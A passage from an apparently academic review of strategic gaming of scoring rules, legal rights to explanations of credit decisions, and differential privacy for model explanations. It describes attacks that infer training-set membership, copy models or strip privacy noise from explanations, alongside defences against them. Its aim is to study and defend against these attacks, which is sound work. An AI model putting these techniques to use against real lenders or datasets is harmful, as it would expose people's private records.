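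Secrecy hurt the lender in Ghalme and colleagues' study because applicants fell short of the threshold, but here it helps the bank when they do. The results differ because of who falls short. A lender that raises its threshold to allow for gaming makes good applicants change their features to qualify, and it loses those who fall short. If the bank leaves its threshold at the income where people start to repay, everyone below it is a bad risk, so the bank benefits when they fall short. A lender that relies on vagueness should therefore not also raise its threshold.

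Barsotti and colleagues also let some people copy others. Each imitator mixed their own best response with the average change made by a random sample of non-imitators. Both more imitators and stronger imitation led to fewer new false positives, and people who could repay made up a larger share of the new approvals. People near the threshold copied those far below it, who had given up, and so faked too little to get approved. This result depends on whom people copy, since applicants who copied only those who got the loan would presumably spread successful fakes.

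The simulation has one real feature, one observable feature and a single round of adaptation, after which the bank does not retrain. The costs are assumptions, and no real customers took part. The simulated bank never accuses anyone who declares their true income. Real checks do sometimes accuse honest people, and a bank that tightened them would have to weigh fewer fakes against more false accusations. The main measure counts only wrong approvals, so it would miss any good applicants whom vague explanations put off.

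### What the law requires

The law requires many lenders to give some explanation of their decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled a long argument over whether European data protection law entitles people to an explanation, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little about how it had reached her score, and what it did tell her suggested that her credit was very good.

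The CJEU held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and clear enough for the person to contest the decision. A company can't meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a description of every step. The Court also indicated that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

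Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, that claim alone doesn't settle what a company must disclose. *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, by the law firm Stibbe, explains that courts and data protection authorities can obtain the protected information and weigh the company's interest against the customer's. They then decide which details, if any, the company can keep from the customer.

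Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain *high-risk* AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone. The organisation must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when a human makes the final decision and the GDPR right may not apply.

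Whether Article 86 already applies is open to argument. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties of providers and deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone have applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies rather than the one on high-risk systems, so on its wording it probably already applies. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect, but a cautious lender would assume that the right exists now.

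In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons in an *adverse-action notice*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give these reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on a sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and one of the main ones. It also noted that a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires employers, landlords and insurers who act on consumer reports to give notices.

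The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. As of late 2026, American lenders must still give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, but they no longer have this guidance on how to do so with complex models.

### Silence, noise and blocking under these laws

A lender in either jurisdiction can't refuse to explain a rejection just because the applicant might use the explanation to game the rule, but it doesn't have to reveal the rule. An American notice might give "debts too high" as the reason. From that, the applicant at (4, 5) learns which rating to work on but not the weights or the threshold. This is much the same position as that of the people in Ghalme and colleagues' study, who knew roughly what would get them accepted but fell short of the threshold. The law therefore often leaves applicants with the kind of partial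 knowledge that did so much damage in that study, and a lender that has raised its threshold may do better to reveal more than the law requires.

Companies can still withhold explanations when they are not making a real decision about someone. The right under the GDPR covers a person's own data and decisions that significantly affect them, and people are meant to use it "at reasonable intervals". The ruling does not oblige a lender to offer a free simulator that explains invented records. A company whose model sorts photographs or recommends films will usually have no duty to explain its predictions.

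Adding noise to explanations is legally riskier. A lender can probably round its numbers or describe its threshold loosely, since the CJEU asks for an intelligible account rather than an exact one. But if random error makes the explanation name the wrong reason, it no longer describes what the lender "actually applied", nor does it give an American applicant the principal reason. The more noise the lender needs to confuse a gaming applicant, the more likely it is to break the law. The announcements that Cohen and colleagues study have a similar problem, because a true statement such as "the threshold is 1.8 or 2" works only if the applicant draws the wrong conclusion from it.

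These laws only partly allow a lender to cut off a suspected user for good, as the system does in the signalling game. The lender may close that person's access to a simulator, but if it later rejects their real application, it still owes them an explanation and can't withhold it on suspicion alone. The laws also allow it to ask applicants for evidence of their income and debts, the kind of check that made precise explanations safe in the simulated bank.

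## A field experiment in Kenya with a published decision rule

Most of the evidence on secrecy comes from simulated applicants whose reactions follow a formula. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured how real people reacted in an experiment in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. The researchers paid participants according to rules applied to their phone use, and told only some of them the rule. Unless another source is named, the figures below come from the updated analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025).

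Björkegren and colleagues chose phones because many Kenyan lenders use phone records to score borrowers. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan, and people had already begun to game the scores. They cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

### Measuring what it costs to change a behaviour

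Financial regulations did not allow the researchers to make loans, so they gave people money instead. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones. An app on each phone recorded over 1,000 features of how it was used, such as calls, texts and battery level. Each week, participants received about $1 for uploading their data, plus whatever they earned from a "challenge" shown in the app. A challenge could pay up to 250 Kenyan shillings at first, and later up to 1,000, or about $10. Payments in the final stage averaged between $3 and $4 a week, not much less than a typical digital loan of $4.80.

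In some weeks the challenge required nothing, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others it paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers chose each person's rate at random, and sometimes it was a deduction instead of a payment. Because the rates were random, differences in behaviour between people on high and low rates must come from the payments or from chance.

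To turn these differences into costs, they assume that a person who normally does x̄ of something and changes to x bears a cost of ½c(x − x̄)². If each unit earns β, the best choice is

x = x̄ + β/c

A small c means that a small payment produces a large change. The table shows some of the estimates, in US cents.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost, c | Predicted weekly change if each unit pays 1 cent |
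|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 more |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 more |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 more |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 1 more |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | Practically none |

The estimates for individual behaviours are imprecise. In a simpler analysis, each extra cent per text led people to send 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16.1. But the response across all behaviours together was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

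### Fitting weights that still work after people respond

Suppose the organisation wants to pay each person an amount y that depends on something it can't observe, such as their income. An ordinary regression chooses an intercept α and weights β that predict y from people's normal behaviour. The robust estimator predicts y from the behaviour that the weights themselves will cause:

minimise the average of [y − α − Σ βₖ(x̄ₖ + βₖ/cₖᵢ)]²

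Here k stands for a behaviour and i for a person. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record each person's normal behaviour, and collect the true y for a sample of people.
2. Estimate the costs, and how much they vary between people, from the randomised payments.
3. For any candidate weights, predict how far each person will shift each behaviour, and calculate the resulting error in the payments.
4. Choose the weights and intercept with the smallest error after the shift.

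An example shows why a feature that is easy to fake gets less weight. Suppose y = 2.4·x₁ + 1.8·x₂, where x₁ measures texts and x₂ measures calls, both in standard deviations from the average and unrelated to each other. Half of the people can't change their behaviour at all. For the other half, c is 0.5 for texts and 2 for calls.

An ordinary regression finds the weights 2.4 and 1.8, which predict y perfectly as long as nobody reacts. But the people who can react increase their texts by 2.4/0.5 = 4.8 and their calls by 1.8/2 = 0.9, which raises their scores by 2.4 × 4.8 + 1.8 × 0.9 = 13.1 undeserved points.

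| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Points gained by people who can react | Average squared error after they react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.4 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 86.3 |
| Ordinary, with all scores lowered by 6.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 43.2 |
| Best rule without texts | 0 | 1.43 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Robust | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

If everyone could react equally easily, they would all gain the same number of points, and the organisation could cancel the gain by lowering the intercept. The second row shows that lowering the intercept doesn't work when only half of them can react. The robust rule cuts the weight on texts by two thirds and the weight on calls by one third. It does better than dropping texts altogether because texts still contain information about y. However, the robust rule has an error of 3.9 even if nobody games it, whereas the ordinary rule would then have no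 error.

A decision rule can even give more weight to a feature that is easy to fake. This can happen when the people who find it easiest to change their behaviour are also the ones the organisation wants to reward, because their gaming helps to identify them.

Many organisations instead keep their rule secret and retrain it after people have adapted. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three features. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, the weights were still swinging, with a squared error of 8,401 in one round and 1,101 in the next. The robust rule's error was 6.9. This is an extreme case, because they chose values that make gaming very damaging. In a simulation based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

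### People who knew the rule and people who didn't

In the final stage, the challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the app guesses you are a high-income earner" or have another characteristic, such as being intelligent or married. Each rule was a formula that used at most three behaviours. The ordinary version was fitted with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero.

For income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.40 for each text sent and added 0.07 for each text received. The robust rule kept most of the payment for calls (0.54) but reduced the deduction for texts sent to 0.11. It also dropped the payment for texts received and deducted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening.

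The researchers randomly chose who would learn the rule. Participants in the secret condition saw only the offer. Those in the disclosed condition also saw the formula in words and sliders that calculated the payment for any amount of each relevant behaviour. After participants had seen the rule for a characteristic, the researchers never gave them a secret challenge about it.

People who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong. In the income challenge, they made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts than in normal weeks, while people who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant, but the pattern was similar across all the challenges. Seeing the formula raised the share of estimated changes that were in the direction that paid from 38.5% to 75.4%.

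### How the robust rule performed

The next table shows the root mean squared error between the payments people received and what they should have received given their actual characteristics. This measures the typical mistake, counting large mistakes more heavily. The results combine all the characteristics and cover about 3,900 person-weeks. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule | p-value of the difference |
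|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 (0.08) | $3.71 (0.07) | 0.089 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 (0.17) | $4.13 (0.13) | 0.021 |

Compared with keeping the ordinary rule secret, disclosing it raised error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), while switching to the robust rule and disclosing that would raise error by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The 2020 version put the second figure at about 8%. The robust rule's error was 11% larger when disclosed than when secret. For income alone, the disclosed robust rule also did better, at $3.48 against $3.68, but that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

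Secrecy made the rule more accurate in the Kenyan experiment, but it did harm in Ghalme and colleagues' study because good applicants fell just short of a threshold. The Kenyan payments rose gradually with the score, so someone who misjudged the rule lost a few shillings rather than a whole loan.

The standard errors understate the uncertainty about the size of the disclosure effect. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they favoured characteristics for which the ordinary and robust rules differed enough, a criterion not in their registered plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to gaming. If they had chosen characteristics at random, the robust rule's advantage would probably have been smaller.

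The appendix also repeats the comparison without people whom the researchers had earlier paid to change the behaviours in the rule. When both rules are disclosed, the robust rule still has a smaller error than the ordinary one ($4.11 against $4.68). But the ordinary rule's error under secrecy is $5.12 (standard error 0.45), higher than when it is disclosed. The evidence for the robust rule's advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence for the 23% cost of disclosure.

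The rules were also poor predictors even before anyone gamed them. In a regression, ten phone behaviours explained under 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence test scores. A lender with more informative features could lose more accuracy to gaming, but would also have more reason to keep using features that people can fake.

The theory greatly overestimated how much gaming would hurt the ordinary rule, predicting an error of $7.78 under disclosure when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, and that precise cost estimates may not be essential.

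An inexpensive survey gives some support for this. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would react to payments. The guesses implied that calls were only 1.4 times as costly to add as texts, but the ratio measured in the experiment was about 14. Even so, a rule based on the guesses cut the simulated error for income from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for a rule based on measured costs. The guesses didn't help for intelligence.

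### From a published rule to individual explanations

Participants who saw the formula learned how the rule treated everybody, but nobody received an explanation of why their own payment was low, like the one a rejected borrower would get for a rejection. The sliders let people test invented behaviour as often as they liked, like a lender's free online simulator. But everyone who had the sliders also had the formula, so the experiment can't show what people would have learned from repeated testing alone.

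The stakes were also lower than for a loan someone badly needs, and nobody had to repay the money. Almost every response was gaming rather than improvement, because the organisers had recorded most of the characteristics before the challenges began and because sending fewer texts, for example, doesn't raise anyone's income.

People also game the rules for real benefits, where more money is involved. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Camacho and Conover of a welfare programme in Colombia, where manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the eligibility formula. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. The Colombian officials knew the formula and the Indonesian households could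 guess what the question was for, but neither study examined people who received individual explanations.

Experiments that let people apply again come closer to a borrower's position. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, Gemalmaz and Yin (2024) asked participants to play small business owners applying to an AI lender. Each application costs money and approval brings a reward. After each decision, participants can pay to try to improve their qualifications, and can apply again or stop. Most models of gaming leave out the possibility that a rejected applicant gives up. But the study is mainly about how a model's fairness affects people's behaviour, not what an explanation adds. To measure that, an experiment would have to let everyone reapply on the same terms and randomly vary whether they received only the decision, an explanation of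 their own case or the whole rule.

### Applicants who ask a chatbot

An applicant who has no explanation from the lender can still ask a chatbot what to do. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested whether such advice resembles the theoretical best response. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each person should divide their effort between features. The theoretical response assumes that the person knows the scoring rule, while the chatbots received only a description of the task and the person. The table shows the average rise in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

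| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable stand-in for chatbot advice in most settings. In some cases the advice raised scores more than the theory predicted. This can happen because the theoretical applicant stops when the gain isn't worth further effort, while a chatbot that doesn't know the rule may recommend too much effort.

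For loans, however, the advice achieved at most about a tenth of the theoretical gain. An applicant who knew this lender's rule would have put most of their effort into taking out more property loans, and would even have lowered their income slightly. GPT-5 gave the conventional advice to reduce debts, use less of the available credit and earn more, with almost no effort going into property loans. Sensible general advice doesn't reveal a particular model's quirks, so an explanation from the lender would be most valuable to an applicant trying to game the model when those quirks matter.

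Neither test included actual loan repayments, so whether the conventional advice made people better borrowers depends on which model of repayment is correct. If the lender's rule is correct, advice from all three chatbots slightly lowered people's chances of repaying. Under a neural network trained on the same data, GPT-5's advice raised those chances by 0.092, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response.

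The chatbots also gave different advice to different people, while the theory predicted the same changes for everyone in a given setting. A lender that adjusts its rule for gaming can cancel a change that everybody makes by lowering the intercept, as in the two-feature example, but this doesn't work for changes that vary from person to person.

All three models were released by August 2025, and newer ones may give better advice. The simulated applicants also did exactly what the chatbot recommended, but real people may not. The Kenyan participants had the formula on their screens, and about a quarter of the changes the researchers measured still went in the wrong direction.

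## Limiting what all explanations together reveal

The robust rule in Kenya limited what people could gain by knowing how the organisation scored them, but it didn't protect the people whose records the organisation used to build the rule. A lender can protect those people and still explain its decisions by limiting how much all of its explanations together depend on any one record. *Differential privacy* guarantees this limit mathematically. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) presents a system that draws on a single privacy budget for all its explanations.

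### What epsilon and delta promise

Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's record and the other does not. A user sends queries z₁, …, zₖ and receives explanations φ₁, …, φₖ from the first dataset, or φ′₁, …, φ′ₖ from the second. The system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets, every series of queries and every choice of sets S₁, …, Sₖ,

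Pr[φ₁ ∈ S₁, …, φₖ ∈ Sₖ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[φ′₁ ∈ S₁, …, φ′ₖ ∈ Sₖ] + δ

A small epsilon (ε) means the user would have been almost as likely to get the same answers without that person's record. At ε = 0.1, for example, the record can make any series of answers at most 1.105 times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. Patel and colleagues set δ between 0.0000001 and 0.00001.

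The definition puts a ceiling on membership inference. If the sets contain exactly the answers that would make an attacker say "member", the inequality becomes

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 0.1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can identify more than about 0.11% of members, which is hardly better than guessing. This holds whatever method the attacker uses and whatever they already know.

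### Adding up the cost of many explanations

Each new explanation reveals a little more, so the costs accumulate. By simple addition, 50 explanations at ε = 0.1 cost 5.0. That total allows for the worst case, in which every answer points strongly towards the same conclusion about a person. With random noise this is very unlikely, and the *advanced composition* theorem takes advantage of that. For k explanations, it gives a total of

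ε√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

where δ′ is an extra allowance, added to the deltas of the individual explanations. With k = 50, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, the two terms are 3.39 and 0.53, so the total is about 3.9.

The last column of the table applies the ceiling on membership inference to the smaller of the two totals.

| Explanations at ε = 0.1 | Total by simple addition | Total by advanced composition | Most members an attacker could identify at 0.1% false positives |
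|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 5% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 35% |
| 500 | 50.0 | 16.0 | No useful limit |

Simple addition gives the better total for up to 28 explanations. The ceilings cover every possible attack, so a real attacker would usually do worse. Even so, a total of 3.9 would not rule out an attack like the one by Liu and colleagues, which identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members at this false positive rate.

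### How the algorithm explains a prediction

The method of Patel and colleagues works like LIME, except that it fits its linear formula to real records, called the *explanation dataset*, which are often part of the training data. For a query z, it looks for the weights φ that minimise

(1/m) Σ α(‖x − z‖) · (φ·(x − z) − f(x))²

Here m is the number of records, f(x) is the model's prediction for record x, and α gives less weight to records further from z. The algorithm improves φ in small steps:

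1. It starts from arbitrary weights.
2. It calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly.
3. It adds random noise to the gradient and moves the weights a little in the direction that should reduce the error.
4. If the weights, taken together as an arrow, are longer than 1, it shortens the arrow to length 1. Then it returns to step 2, up to a set number of times.

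The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any one record on the gradient. Patel and colleagues choose α so that this effect is never more than 1/m. A lender with a million records therefore needs much less noise than one with a thousand. The noise required also grows in proportion to the square root of the number of features.

In a test on 1,000 film reviews at ε = 0.1, the private explanations shared an average of 3.9 of their five most influential words with LIME's. Stricter privacy made the explanations less accurate. On census data, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 increased the average excess error about 22-fold, though only to 0.0057.

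### Saving budget by reusing earlier answers

Once the system has released a private explanation, it can reuse that explanation without revealing anything new about the data. If a new query is close enough to one it has already explained, the system returns the earlier explanation. It does this only with explanations it calculated from scratch for the earlier query. Otherwise, an explanation could be passed along a chain of similar queries to one far from the query it was calculated for, where it may no longer be accurate.

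If no earlier query is close enough, the system can still start from an earlier explanation. It picks one that already fits the new query well, choosing partly at random so that the choice itself reveals little. The calculation then needs fewer steps, and the privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of steps. With 95 steps, the loss is √(95/300), or about 56%, of the loss with 300.

Patel and colleagues tested this with 4,500 queries on each of two datasets, allowing up to 300 steps per query. The system needed all 300 steps for only 73 queries on the census data and 94 on the film reviews. It used most of its budget on about the first 100 queries. A faster version averaged 43 steps on the census data and 28 on the reviews, but it has no general guarantee of accuracy.

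Reuse saves less of the budget when the queries have little in common. Queries from sparse parts of the census data used more of the budget than queries from a dense cluster. The system also had to do the full calculation for 87 out of 500 queries to an overfitted model, compared with 58 for one that was not. Unusual people and overfitted models are often the most exposed to membership inference, and queries involving them also use up the budget fastest.

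The algorithm as printed leaves one measurement without noise. After it picks an explanation as its starting point, it measures directly from the data how well that explanation fits the new query, and uses the result to set the number of steps. One record among a million can hardly change this measurement, but a strict privacy guarantee would require adding noise to it or fixing the number of steps.

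### When the budget runs out

A system can set a budget for questions and refuse to answer once it is used up. *HXAI* (2026) describes an energy system in which each household negotiates such a budget for questions about its data. Questions about particular appliances use more of the budget than questions about trends across an area, but they produce more useful explanations, with a utility score of 83% compared with 67%.

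A lender that must explain every rejection can't stop when its privacy budget runs out. Patel and colleagues instead have the system fit new explanations to the queries it has already answered and their private explanations. This uses no more of the budget because the system never goes back to the real records, so it can continue indefinitely. In their test, it explained another 4,500 queries this way, less accurately than before. These explanations describe the model as it was when the budget ran out, so a lender that retrains its model needs a new budget to explain the new one.

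Opening several accounts gains a user no extra privacy budget under the design of Patel and colleagues, because the budget belongs to the data and the system counts every query, whoever sends it. If each account had its own budget of 5.0, one person with ten accounts, or ten people who shared their answers, could collect answers with a total privacy loss of 50 by simple addition.

If all users share one budget, a malicious user can use it up and leave honest users with the less accurate explanations. Queries about unusual inputs that are far apart from each other would use it up fastest. The lender could limit how much of the budget each account may use, but then the attacker could again benefit from opening extra accounts.

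### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee protects the records that the system uses to calculate explanations. Training records need separate protection because they also affect the explanations through the model. Patel and colleagues show that if the lender trained its model without differential privacy, the epsilon for training records grows in proportion to m·ε, where m is the number of records. With a million records and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 100,000, which is too large to provide any meaningful protection.

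No explanation algorithm can limit what explanations reveal for every model. For example, a training method could produce a model that approves everyone if one particular person is in the training data and rejects everyone otherwise. Any accurate explanation, or even a single prediction, would reveal whether that person was in the data.

The solution is to make the training private as well, usually with *DP-SGD*, a method that adds noise to each training step. Explanations calculated from such a model alone cannot weaken its guarantee. If the explanations also use the training records, the lender must add the two budgets together. Private training can make the model much less accurate. On film reviews, Patel and colleagues got 83.6% accuracy without it, 81% at ε = 10, 74% at ε = 2 and, at ε = 0.5, 52%, which is close to chance when there are two possible answers.

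Private training alone does not protect records that an explanation method reads directly. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested DP-SGD, a private training method, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. At a 0.1% false positive rate, an attack using SHAP explanations identified 5.0% of training records without DP-SGD and 0% with it. For ProtoDash, which selects representative examples, the share fell only from 14.9% to 13.8%.

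Differential privacy does not by itself stop a user from copying the model or gaming its decisions. It hides what each record contributed, but copying and gaming rely on the rule the model learned from all the records together. A lender with a million records could use differential privacy to release weights very close to 0.6 and 0.4, and applicants would still learn that improving their debt rating is the quicker way to a loan. Oksuz and colleagues make the same point about copying, though they describe one study in which private counterfactuals reduced the success of copying almost to what it was without counterfactuals. That protection came from the loss of detail in the answers and is not part of the privacy guarantee.

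The person who asks for an explanation may also need protection. Oksuz and colleagues point out that private training does not stop an attacker from working out the requester's features from a leaked SHAP report, because the requester's record may never have been in the training data. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that researchers did not yet know how private training affects attempts to infer sensitive attributes from explanations.

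### Three recent defences

Ben Hmida and colleagues change the explanations without changing the model. For methods with adjustable settings, such as LIME, their tool DeepLeak searches for settings that leak less. For simpler methods, it limits extreme values, sets weak ones to zero and adds noise. They report that DeepLeak reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average utility loss of no more than 3.3%.

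The utility figure measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, not whether the explanation is still correct. A system that gave everybody the same explanation would get a perfect score. The 3.3% is an average over only the 8 of 45 cases in which this measure got worse, and the largest loss was 8.4%.

During training, Sharma, Fok and Thing's *TIER* hides the pixels that matter most to each prediction. It penalises the model if its predictions then change a lot, or if its confidence falls by very different amounts from one image to another. This is meant to remove the difference between members and non-members that attacks like the one by Liu and colleagues detect. The attack's balanced accuracy fell from 62–87% to 52–60%, where guessing would score 50%. The scores for how well explanations matched the model's behaviour fell to around zero, but none had been above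 0.11 before.

*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) combines private training with *active learning*, which trains the model on only the most informative records. The model cannot leak records it was never trained on. On brain recordings, the combined method used 56% to 79% of the available data.

| Defence | Result against the attack | Measured cost | Tested against an attacker who adapts? |
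|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLeak | 46.5% to 95% less leakage | Explanations up to 8.4% less stable | Not in the main tests |
| *TIER* | Balanced accuracy down to 52–60% | Model accuracy down from 84% to 77% on CIFAR-10, and from 75% to 74% on traffic signs | Partly |
| Private training with active learning | At ε = 3, only 14% of the training records stay hidden from an attacker with counterfactuals | Model accuracy down from 96% to 82–91% on brain recordings | No |

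The defence by Ezzeddine and colleagues worked much better when the attacker had no counterfactuals, keeping 54% of the training records hidden at ε = 3. With private training alone at the same ε, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%, slightly above the 77% it achieved against a model with no defence. This is probably because the system calculates its counterfactuals from the original data, which private training does not protect. The low accuracy without counterfactuals is not very reassuring either, since an attacker who is right 27% of the time could reverse every guess and be right 73% of the time.

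Sharma and colleagues also compared their method with DP-SGD and found that private training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84% to 40%, even at ε = 100. Ben Hmida and colleagues report a loss of only 10% on the same dataset at ε = 8, a far stricter guarantee. They trained on five times as many images, and private training works better with more data. The comparison in *TIER* therefore probably overstates how much accuracy private training has to lose.

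### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence may stop the attack that its designers tested and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. DeepLeak tunes its settings against a particular attack, and its main results measure leakage with the same attack. Ezzeddine and colleagues let the attacker use counterfactuals but did not design an attack around private training or active learning.

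Sharma and colleagues went further by training an attack on the defended model using its real members and non-members, which a real attacker would not know. The defence reduced this attack's accuracy from 89% to 51% on traffic signs and from 71% to 58% on CIFAR-100. But the attack relied on the same kind of evidence the defence was built to remove. They did not test attackers who change their methods, and left that for future work.

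Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra (2026), in *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations*, show how much adapting an attack can matter. They studied models that learn from networks, such as records of who knows whom, and added differentially private noise to the models' explanations. The attacker tries to work out which members of the network are connected.

With gradient explanations at ε = 5, an existing attack that did not allow for the noise had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.53 on seven datasets. This is about the same as guessing, so the defence appeared to work perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues then trained a diffusion model to remove the privacy noise. Models of this type generate images by removing noise step by step. Their attacker knew what kind of noise the system used and roughly how much, and saw explanations for half of the network. The new attack's AUC was above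 0.7 on five of the seven datasets, and came close to guessing only when ε was 0.1 or lower.

This is consistent with the mathematics of differential privacy. An epsilon of 5 is a weak guarantee, since it allows one record to make an answer up to 148 times as likely. The noise was also set for one explanation at a time, so the total epsilon for explaining half the network would have been much higher than 5. A lender that advertised the epsilon of a single explanation would overstate the safety of its system.

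### Why turning off explanations is not enough

If a lender stopped offering explanations and returned only a probability of repayment, users could still calculate their own explanations. LIME works from predictions alone, and Allana and colleagues put SHAP in the same group of methods.

Users can also estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time, as they can when copying a model. Three queries are enough to do this for the lender's rule.

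| Debt rating | Income rating | Probability of repayment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 35.43% | |
| 4.1 | 5 | 36.82% | +1.39 points |
| 4 | 5.1 | 36.35% | +0.92 points |

The two changes are in the same proportion as the lender's weights. Turning off explanations removes information that users could not get from predictions, such as actual training records. But Oksuz and colleagues cite attacks on images that copy models or reconstruct private inputs, and these attacks still benefit from explanations the attacker calculates independently.

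Protecting only the predictions doesn't work either. MemGuard, an older defence, alters a model's confidence scores to disrupt membership attacks. Oksuz and colleagues report that attacks guided by explanations still reached an AUC between 0.872 and 0.885 against it. A privacy budget that counts explanations but allows unlimited exact predictions also leaves one of the two outputs unprotected.

### What honest users receive

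Suppose the lender's weights are 0.6 for debt and 0.4 for income, and it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each. Income will appear to matter more than debt in about 24% of explanations. If an honest applicant asks the same question twice and the lender draws new noise each time, the two answers will disagree about 36% of the time on which feature matters more.

An attacker who asks 50 times can average the answers, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to less than 0.03. The average will then almost always put the two features in the correct order. Adding new noise to each answer therefore harms one-time users more than people who keep asking, unless the system also limits the total budget.

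Reusing answers largely solves this problem. In Patel and colleagues' system, someone who repeats a question normally gets the stored explanation again, so honest users don't see contradictions and attackers have no varying answers to average. But if the stored explanation is wrong, asking again won't correct it, and people with similar records may get the same error.

Training a model with differential privacy also changes its explanations. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares explanations from models trained with and without it. The explanations contain conditions with thresholds, and private training shifted those thresholds noticeably. The shifts were about the same size at every epsilon tested, so weakening the privacy guarantee did not bring the explanations closer to those from the non-private models.

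### Whether people trust altered explanations

People may not notice that an explanation is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without checking them closely. If applicants treat a lender's explanations the same way, adding noise would not reduce their trust, but it would lead some applicants to work on the wrong feature.

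People react to inconsistencies they notice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies within the explanations could reduce reliance on the wrong answers. That helps users when an inconsistency signals a mistake. However, noise added to protect privacy can make explanations inconsistent even when the prediction is right, and people might then reject good advice.

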